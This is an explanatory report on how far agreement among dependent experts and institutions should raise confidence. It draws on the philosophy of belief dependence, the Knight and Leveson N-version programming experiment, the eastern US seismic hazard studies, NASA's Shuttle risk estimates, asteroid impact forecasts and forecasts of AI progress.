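For asteroids, the possibility of error matters most when the calculated probability of impact is extremely low. The observations of 2024 YR4 in February 2026 put the Moon almost 28 standard deviations from the asteroid's expected path. If we took the bell curve literally, the probability of a lunar impact would have about 170 zeros after the decimal point. That figure isn't believable, because a mistake in the observations or the software is vastly more likely. The matching results from NASA and ESA are useful here because they make a software mistake less likely.

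### How many experts is a group worth?

Most groups of experts are only partly independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. This report calls that smaller number the effective number of experts.

Suppose that n experts estimate a quantity, such as a distance or a date, and we take the average. Each expert's error has the same variance, s², which is the average of the squared error. If the errors are independent, the average of the n estimates has a variance of s²/n. If instead the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the variance is larger:

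s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same error. To find the effective number of experts, we ask how many independent experts would give an average with the same variance. The answer is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

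| Correlation between errors | 2 experts | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/r, however many join. Each expert's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is the expert's own. Averaging over more people cancels out the individual parts but not the shared part. At a correlation of 0.5, the shared part accounts for half the variance, so even a thousand experts can at most halve the variance of a single expert's estimate, which two independent experts would also do.

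Clemen and Winkler focused mainly on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables, which they thought a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. The simple version of the formula above also assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair's errors have the same correlation, and that the errors average out to zero. The asteroid centres do not fit the equal-correlation assumption well, because ESA and NEODyS use related software, so their errors are probably more similar to each other's than to NASA's.

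The formula also requires the correlation, and small differences in it change the result a lot. Ten experts count as 5.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1 but only 2.7 at 0.3. Someone going by an impression that a group is "fairly independent" could easily be wrong by that much. The safest way to find the correlation is to compare the experts' past errors, which is possible only where outcomes are known.

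Finally, estimates can be nearly the same even when the correlation between their errors is low, as with the two thermometers in one room. A low correlation also doesn't make a group's average new evidence of danger. Ten independent measurements of an asteroid's position locate it more precisely than one, which may raise or lower the estimated chance of an impact.

### Followers who repeat a leader

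Goldman's *Experts* discusses the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman argues that a thousand people on the guru's side should count as one, though a novice who counts heads might be impressed by their number. He shows this with the same likelihood ratios as in the example of the two experts.

Suppose X believes a claim and Y agrees. To account for Y's agreement, we multiply the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of two probabilities: that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, and that Y would agree with X if it were false. If these probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. This happens when Y is a devoted follower of X who always agrees. It also happens when Y is a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, as long as that percentage is the same whether X is right or wrong.

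Two philosophers objected to Goldman's principle. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argued that it is not true in general, that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that novices may, with some qualifications, side with the larger number of experts. He found some truth in the principle, which he explained using what economists call information cascades. Suppose two diners choose the same restaurant. A third has heard slightly better things about the one next door, but sees the other two and sensibly follows them. Everyone who comes later does the same, so the long queue reflects little more than what the first two diners knew.

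Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that even people who depend on someone else's opinion usually add some support for it, as long as they think about whether to accept it. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, he has a chance to catch a mistake, so his agreement should make us more confident that Beth is right.

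Suppose a question has two possible answers that initially seem equally likely, and Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad blindly copies her, their shared answer has an 83% chance of being right, the same as Beth's alone. If he instead checks her answer, correcting half of her mistakes and never changing a right answer, an answer they agree on has a 91% chance of being right. If he solves the problem himself and is as reliable as Beth, that chance is 96%. Agreement from someone who only checks the first answer can therefore add more than half as much to the chance of being right as agreement from an independent solver.

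Goldman and Lackey disagree less on this point than it first appears. Goldman accepts that Y's agreement adds weight if Y listened to X's reasons, looked for problems that X had missed, and found the reasons sound. Someone who does that is less likely to agree when X is wrong than when X is right, so the ratio is above 1.

The case is harder when a follower checks the leader's reliability but not the answer. Lackey thinks that if Chad copies Beth because he has found her to be good at logic, his agreement should still count for something. Barnett replies that only Chad's opinion of Beth helps us. We would have just as much reason to believe her answer if Chad had told us that he trusted her and then missed the exam through illness. This seems right, so when an organisation adopts another's forecast, readers should treat that as vouching for the forecaster, not as a second forecast.

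Barnett's test is whether we could have predicted the agreement in advance. He imagines a woman who judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people judge it from the way chickens walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If she thinks a chicken is female and the millions all think it is male, the chicken is equally likely to be either. The millions may never have met or copied one another, but we can predict all their judgments from any one of them.

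By the same reasoning, occasional disagreement doesn't prove that two people are independent. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and writes down the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six. Otherwise he copies her. He disagrees with her about one time in six, and he is right more often than not, but his answer adds no information once we know Beth's. The asteroid centres' slightly different peaks for 2024 YR4 are therefore weaker evidence of independence than the differences in their software.

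### Experts who share a cause

People can make the same mistake without copying each other or using the same method. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of a jury on a sunny day. If the good weather makes all the jurors slightly more sympathetic to the defendant, their opinions will be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the weather a common cause of those opinions. Any evidence that all the jurors hear is also a common cause.

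They argue that we should judge independence after taking all such causes into account. Once we know the weather, the evidence and whether the defendant is guilty, we should learn nothing more about one juror's opinion from another's. Jurors who don't influence one another can meet this condition quite easily, but it guarantees much less than people usually expect from a large group.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains the usual expectation. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their opinions are independent once we know the truth, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that this no longer holds when the members share evidence that is occasionally misleading. If several doctors rely on one pregnancy test and it gives a rare false negative, most of them will be wrong, and adding more doctors will make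 a wrong majority even more likely.

Suppose the shared evidence points the right way in nine cases out of ten, and each person then has an 80% chance of being right. In the tenth case the evidence is misleading, and each person has only a 20% chance. One person will be right 74% of the time, and a majority of three people 82% of the time. Larger groups get closer to 90% but can't exceed it without new evidence, because the shared evidence misleads most people in one case out of ten.

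Similarly, agreement among the asteroid centres is almost entirely a check on one another's calculations, and adds almost nothing to the evidence that an asteroid will hit. However many centres agree, we can't be more confident in their figure than we are in the observations and assumptions they share.

How much a second centre's matching estimate should change a reader's mind depends on how much the reader trusted the first centre. Suppose one centre announces a 1.2% chance of impact, and the true chance is practically zero if it has made a mistake. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance of a mistake should put the chance of impact at about 1.19%, so a matching figure from a second centre will make almost no difference. A reader who remembers 1998 might think there is a 50% chance of a mistake, and so put the chance of impact at 0.6%. If a second centre then gets the same answer with different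 software, this reader should move most of the way to 1.2%, because two unrelated mistakes would hardly ever produce the same number.

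## Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

A second estimate made with different software is reassuring only if the two programs go wrong in different ways. Engineers have relied on the assumption that people who write programs separately will make separate mistakes to keep aircraft and railways safe. In the 1980s, two computer scientists tested that assumption with 27 programs. In the same decade, two organisations estimated the earthquake hazard at the same American nuclear plants and got such different results that their sponsors asked a committee to rethink how such studies use experts.

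### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and adds that people are experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made programs easy to write. The method is appealing because if three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

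*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers were already relying on the assumption that they do. The Airbus A310 had two programs for the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Others had proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that matching outputs were right. A layperson uses the same reasoning when trusting two risk estimates because they match.

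Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any reference books, as separate companies would. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a shared set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

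They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

Most of the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on only about 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight failed.

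To find out whether this was more than chance, Knight and Leveson calculated how many joint failures to expect from independent programs. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the programs' individual failure rates, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum, over all 27 programs, of each program's chance of being the only one to fail. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. For a million inputs, this gives about 126 expected joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

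Some pairs of programs were much worse than this average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from California, failed on 936, including all of those 323. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

Voting still made failures less common. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for a single program and 4 in 100,000 for a vote among three, which is about 17 times better. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 1 in a million. Assuming independence would therefore have made the system look nearly 40 times more reliable than it was.

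### Why the programs failed together

In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same bad habits from the same teachers.

Some students made the same mistake. You can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot about 180°. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to an unclear specification.

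Other joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) argue that, broadly, the same inputs can be difficult for different programs for different reasons.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program fails at random on 5% of the hard ones, and that no program ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they actually fail together on one in 40,000, which is 100 times as often. This can happen even if the programmers have nothing in common, because the difficulty of the input is a common cause of failure, like the sunny day that affects a whole jury.

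About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They also suggest that this share may be high because earlier checking had already removed many of the faults unique to one program. Compilers and tests are good at catching one person's careless slip, but may be worse at catching a misunderstanding that many people share. If so, careful checking improves every program, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones a second team would also make.

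### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had done much to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students. In the passages Knight and Leveson quote, the critics call the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. They also point to their own experiment, in which six teams each wrote the same flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

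Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team should have counted how often programs failed on the same input, because that makes a vote go wrong whether or not the faults are identical. The UCLA team had not published any failure rates. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own programs had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that did report failure rates.

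A NASA experiment is a better answer to the critics than the evidence above. Four universities produced 20 programs, using a method closely related to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. That group also found that failures were not independent, but the excess of shared failures seems to have been much smaller. Knight and Leveson give a failure rate of about 2 in 10,000 for a vote among three of those programs, while independence would predict about 1 in 10,000. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the amount of shared error varies greatly between tasks.

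The critics had reason to question the experiment's realism, since most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees and their programs were only a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. But they doubted that professionals would make fewer shared mistakes, and mentioned one participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed on the same inputs as that of a student with none.

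Independence also gets harder to check as programs improve. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish it for extremely reliable software. Programs that hardly ever fail produce too few failures to show whether those failures tend to coincide. Similarly, very rare events provide too few outcomes to show whether the experts who estimate their probability tend to make the same errors, so the effective number of experts is hard to work out.

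### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Shared errors are dangerous because they make separate teams agree. Two studies of earthquakes in the eastern United States disagreed, which turned out to be useful.

The owner of a nuclear plant needs to know how likely the ground is to shake harder than the plant can withstand. A seismic hazard study produces a curve showing, for each strength of shaking, the estimated chance per year of stronger shaking at the site. To draw the curve, experts must judge where earthquakes may start, how large and frequent they are, and how much the shaking weakens on its way to the site. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that experts can reasonably interpret the limited evidence in very different ways.

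Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants. It covered all 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains where plants were then operating. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, sponsored the other, which covered most of the same sites. Both came out in 1989. Livermore questioned its experts individually about the sources of earthquakes and the shaking they cause, then combined their answers. EPRI put its experts on earthquake sources into teams and had its own analysts combine several models of the shaking.

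*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, though the medians were much closer. The difference between the means had important policy consequences and caused "considerable consternation" for several years.

One very high estimate can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of severe shaking at a site. Four of them say 1 in 100,000 and the fifth says 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly 21 times higher. If another study happens not to include the fifth expert, its mean will be 1 in 100,000, and the two studies will appear to disagree badly even though nearly all their experts agree.

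Something like this happened at Livermore. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had nuclear sites of its own, asked three investigators why the studies differed. DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991 Continued* reports concerns about one of Livermore's ground-motion experts, known only as LLNL-AE5. Two of the investigators questioned how this expert had used shaking data from the western United States to build a model for the east. Livermore had already recognised that the expert's input could dominate the upper end of its results, particularly for sites on rock.

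The Livermore mean depended heavily on the most extreme estimates. At the sites Livermore had evaluated, it was generally above the 85th percentile of the study's own range, according to DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992). The mean was meant to summarise the experts' opinions, but it was higher than most of them would support. A lone expert may still be right when everyone else is wrong, so being an outlier is not in itself a reason to be ignored.

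EPRI's results had weaknesses too. One investigator compared them with the historical record and thought some of EPRI's teams might have underestimated how often earthquakes occur. EPRI may also have underestimated the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance. The DOE group decided that nobody should use either study's mean as the single hazard curve for a site.

The group also found that the two studies were very similar. They shared some experts, and the experts' inputs broadly overlapped. They differed mainly in how they treated uncertainty, especially about which model was right. If both had handled it in Livermore's way, their means would probably have been much closer, and the people relying on them would have had less reason to examine the method. That agreement would have been misleading, because the studies would have shared much of their evidence and a fault in how they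 combined opinions.

Livermore later revised its estimates. In the early 1990s, its preliminary results for the Savannah River Site, a DOE nuclear complex in South Carolina, cut the mean chance of shaking above 0.20 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) by a factor of about eight. A change that large and that fast is hard to explain by new knowledge about earthquakes, and it shows how much the original figure depended on choices about experts and uncertainty.

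### A procedure for experts who disagree

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a seven-member committee chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to decide which study had been right, but it chose to recommend a better way of doing such studies. Budnitz and colleagues say that nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap. Their most important conclusion was that differences between hazard studies come mostly from procedure, not from the science.

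Their guidance offers four levels of study. The choice depends on how much an issue affects the hazard, how controversial it is, and how much time and money there is.

| Level | Who makes the final judgement | How other experts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator | Through their published work |
| 2 | A technical integrator | The integrator also contacts them to discuss their views |
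| 3 | A technical integrator | They meet and debate, and the integrator questions them |
| 4 | A technical facilitator and integrator | A panel of experts evaluates the evidence, and the facilitator combines their judgements |

A technical integrator can be one person or a small team. At every level, someone has to take responsibility for the result. Budnitz and colleagues thought that earlier studies had sometimes spread responsibility over so many experts, analysts and other participants that nobody was really responsible.

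They also distinguish several roles for experts. A proponent argues for one hypothesis, as scientists normally do. An evaluator judges how credible each serious hypothesis is. A resource expert knows a particular data set well, such as the geologist who mapped the faults near a site. The same person may take on different roles at different stages, but should not act as a proponent when the study needs an evaluator.

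The integrator must represent "the center, the body, and the range" of views in the informed technical community. This community is partly hypothetical, because "informed" means that everyone in it has seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the evaluators. On a Level 4 panel, each expert gives their own assessment, including its uncertainty, and separately estimates how opinion is distributed across the whole community. Experts can then hold an unusual view without having to claim that many of their colleagues share it.

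The procedure does not try to make everyone agree on one answer. Budnitz and colleagues warn that an apparent consensus may come from negotiation or strong personalities, and may hide how uncertain people are. The committee tried some of these ideas at workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one, but that question exaggerated their disagreement. When they gave weights to the whole range of models, their weights were remarkably similar.

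Budnitz and colleagues prefer to weight experts equally, and expect that enough discussion will usually make equal weights appropriate. But if an expert holds on to an extreme view that neither data nor logic supports well, the facilitator can give that view less weight. This deals with the problem of LLNL-AE5, but it relies on the facilitator's judgement. A facilitator who dismisses outliers too quickly could discount the one expert who has noticed something important.

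Experts on a panel give up some independence so that they can correct one another, as the asteroid centres do when they compare results. This is reasonable if the purpose is to describe what well-informed scientists think, though an accurate description of the community's views will include its mistakes.

### How the procedure has been used and revised

The National Research Council reviewed the guidance and found that it made substantial contributions to the field. The reviewers also noted that it mainly covered how to obtain and combine expert opinion, with much less on how to calculate the hazard from those inputs. The NRC has since published and revised further guidance on the procedure.

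Other organisations have used the procedure outside the eastern United States. Kevin Coppersmith, one of the committee's seven members, was facilitator and integrator for a 1996 study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, and for an update completed in 2008. EPRI also lists Level 3 earthquake studies for a nuclear plant at Thyspunt in South Africa and for 41 sites in British Columbia.

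Hazard estimates for the eastern and central United States kept changing. The NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* records that in 2005 the agency's staff began to examine what higher estimates meant for existing plants. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked every American nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard. According to the NRC, the reassessments drew on Level 3 studies. The plants' owners compared the results with the shaking each plant was designed for, to decide which plants needed a fuller risk study.

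By then the NRC, DOE and EPRI had jointly developed a new model of earthquake sources in the region. According to Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S.*, the model took four years and $7 million to develop and essentially replaced those in use since the late 1980s. The NRC urged the owners of 62 plants, which held 96 of the country's 104 commercial reactors, to use it.

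With a single joint model, regulators don't have to choose between two rival sets of results, but they also lose a second study that might expose a fault in the first, as happened in 1989. Peer reviewers then have to find more of the faults. Budnitz and colleagues recommend involving reviewers from the start of complex studies, while there is still time to fix problems, but concede that this makes them less independent. Reviewers who have helped to shape a method are also less likely than a rival team to question whether it was the right one.

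## When is an institution's reputation a reason to believe its number?

In 1985, NASA's managers estimated that the agency would lose a Space Shuttle only once in about 100,000 flights, which was too optimistic by a factor of more than a thousand. Anyone who believed that figure because it came from NASA would have been misled, and many people believe asteroid estimates for the same reason.

### The Shuttle estimates

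The Shuttle Challenger broke up during its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, compared NASA's risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

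The pessimists based their estimates on counts of past failures. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

The managers replied that those rockets had carried no people. They argued that because the Shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. Few people at NASA seem to have thought such numbers mattered much. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, as saying "statistics don't count for anything".

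Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The managers and the manufacturer, who had the most to gain from a safe engine, gave the lowest risk estimates. Feynman suspected that the managers wanted to reassure the government so it would keep funding them, but he allowed that they might have believed their number and not talked to their own engineers.

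The Shuttles flew 135 missions, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle*, and NASA lost two of them with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers'. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports a NASA official as saying that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. Even on that estimate, the chance of two or more losses would have been only about 1 in 11,000.

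The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, describes how the agency used 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk from the first mission onwards. A press report on NASA's internal safety study, posted on collectSPACE, gives odds of disaster of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. The chance of exactly one loss in those 25 flights was about 19% on these odds and about 20% on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The early record was therefore enough to discredit the managers' figure, but not to show whether the true risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.

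The most pessimistic estimate was not necessarily the best either. Neither shuttle loss began in a main engine. If each flight had carried a 2% chance of an engine disaster, NASA would have had only about a 7% chance of completing 135 flights without one.

Feynman found one part of the Shuttle programme where the agency deserved its reputation. A separate group tested the flight software as if it were a customer trying to find fault with the product. Staff treated any error found at that stage as serious and traced its cause to avoid repeating it. The group had found such errors only about six times. Feynman judged this checking to be of the highest quality, though in the same appendix he criticised the managers' "fantastic" faith in the Shuttle.

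### Thirteen asteroids

NASA's record on asteroids is much better. An asteroid less than a metre wide, 2026 RW1, burned up over the sea north-west of Australia on 6 September 2026. A survey telescope in Arizona had discovered it about seven hours earlier, and ESA's head of planetary defence had said it would enter the atmosphere between 16:00 and 16:30 UTC. *Small Asteroid 2026 RW1 Burns Up Over Indian Ocean* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) gives the time of entry as 16:07, from tracking data.

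A photograph provided a more independent check. In *2026 RW1 = CERNQ52*, Devillepoix (2026) describes how his team at the Global Fireball Observatory, which photographs meteors, found a photographer in Broome, 780 km from the predicted point, and told him where on the horizon to aim. The brightest fireball in his pictures appeared 20 minutes too late and 45 degrees from the right direction, so Devillepoix rejected it. The photographer then found a much fainter one at the correct time, and it lined up with the path predicted by Scout, NASA's system for spotting imminent impacts among newly discovered objects.

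NDTV's *Asteroid Detected Before Impact Explodes Over Australia In Rare Space Event* (2026) reports that NASA described 2026 RW1 as the 13th small object detected in space before it hit Earth. The Asteroid News' *Asteroids discovered before atmospheric entry* lists the first 11, from 2008 TC3 to 2024 XA1, all discovered between 1.8 and 20 hours before impact. Four of them hit in 2024, but *Newsletter January 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, records none in 2025. The 12th was 2026 JN4, in May 2026.

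This is a good record, though a count of 13 overstates it a little. Astronomers can detect an asteroid before it hits without predicting the impact in time. They had only seven observations of 2014 AA, for example, and recognised afterwards that it had hit. For 2026 JN4, confirmation took a re-analysis of the discovery data and at least one credible report from the ground, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026). A list of impacts also leaves out any false alarms, which a complete record would include.

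Predicting an impact a few hours ahead is easier than estimating the probability of one seven years away. Successes like 2026 RW1 show that the software and the observations work, but they do not directly test a figure like the 1.2% for 2024 YR4. The Webb telescope provided better evidence for long-range calculations when it later found 2024 YR4 very close to its predicted position.

An agency can be good at calculating orbits and still miss dangerous asteroids. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide, which no telescope had detected, exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people. NASA's skill at calculating orbits is a much stronger reason to trust its probability for a known asteroid than to feel safe from unknown ones.

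### What a layperson can check

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein note that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be very good with figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The auditor may feel equally sure of both judgements, so confidence is a poor guide to skill. Similarly, an organisation's reputation is a reason to believe its number only if it earned that reputation on similar estimates.

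To check whether an institution's reputation supports its number, people can start with its earlier forecasts. These should have numbers and dates, and somebody should have counted the misses as well as the hits. Goldman lists past record among the evidence novices can use to judge experts. But a short record can rule out only the worst estimates, as the Shuttle's first 25 flights show.

When the record is short, the method matters more. Ullian's figure came from a count that other people could repeat and argue about. The managers offered only a phrase about what a crewed vehicle must be like. Most laypeople can't check a calculation, but they can see whether its authors have published enough for outsiders to try. An open method can still be biased. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed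 much more often on early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. Those assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after its makers have found and fixed the early faults.

Kahneman and Klein came from opposing traditions. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions quickly. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A nurse who cares for premature babies can learn to recognise an infection early because infection produces real signs and test results soon show whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein doubted that anyone could develop such skill at long-term political forecasting.

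The Shuttle managers had feedback but misread it. By January 1986 they had 24 successful launches, but a run like that had a 79% chance of happening even if 1 flight in 100 ended in disaster. Hot gas had also eroded some of the rubber rings that sealed the boosters. The rings were not designed to erode, so this was a warning. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and officials took this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

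How a mistake would affect the forecaster also matters. If an asteroid centre publishes a bad number, new observations may expose it within days, as happened to Marsden in 1998. The managers at NASA faced the opposite incentive, because an honest estimate might have cost them money at once, while the astronauts bore most of the risk of a false one. This only partly overlaps with Goldman's question about interests and bias, since a forecaster with nothing to gain from any particular answer may still be careless if nobody will ever check.

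### The record of AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. It publishes the questions and results, so readers can compare the short-term forecasts with what happened.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

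The size of this mistake is hard to judge because the test was small. A reader commented under the results that there were 15 hard problems, so 33% means five of them and 14% means about two. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. By that combined count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to what AI could already do. It still beat the forecast easily, since the question was about a single model.

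In earlier results, the institute also found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). These misses are not separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from one institute's questions and concern tests that AI companies were trying to do well on. They do suggest a shared error, because experts and superforecasters were wrong in the same direction despite their different training.

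A newer forecast has been closer so far. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon that METR, a group that tests AI models, would report by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of the longest software task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, before it closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

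Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates, on a ten-point scale, of AI's impact by 2040. The superforecasters had started lower and moved about twice as far. The panel members may have learned from their mistakes, but they could also have raised their estimates because everyone around them had become more excited about AI.

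The panel's median expert gives 2050 for AGI on a demanding definition, and the misses do not settle whether that forecast is also too late. AI may improve quickly on tests and much more slowly at whole jobs, as many forecasters who expect AGI late predict. The record does show that neither group has earned the authority on AI that the asteroid centres have on orbits. It also shows that these forecasters open their forecasts to correction, unlike most people who offer dates for AGI.

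### Interests and selection

AI companies raise money from investors who hope the technology will soon be very powerful. A company leader who says AGI is near may therefore be influenced by the need for funding, as NASA's managers may have been by their budget. But predicting AGI soon can also hurt a company, for instance by encouraging governments to regulate it. Company leaders also see their own results before anyone else does, so they may be both biased and well informed.

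Their statements are often too vague to score. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as predicting "ten-person, billion-dollar companies pretty soon". The institute asked its panel when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion each, in 2025 dollars. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032. Anyone will be able to check that answer, unlike "pretty soon". Altman has been more specific elsewhere. When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to him that two or three people with AIs would be running billion-dollar companies in about two and a half years, Altman replied that it could happen sooner.

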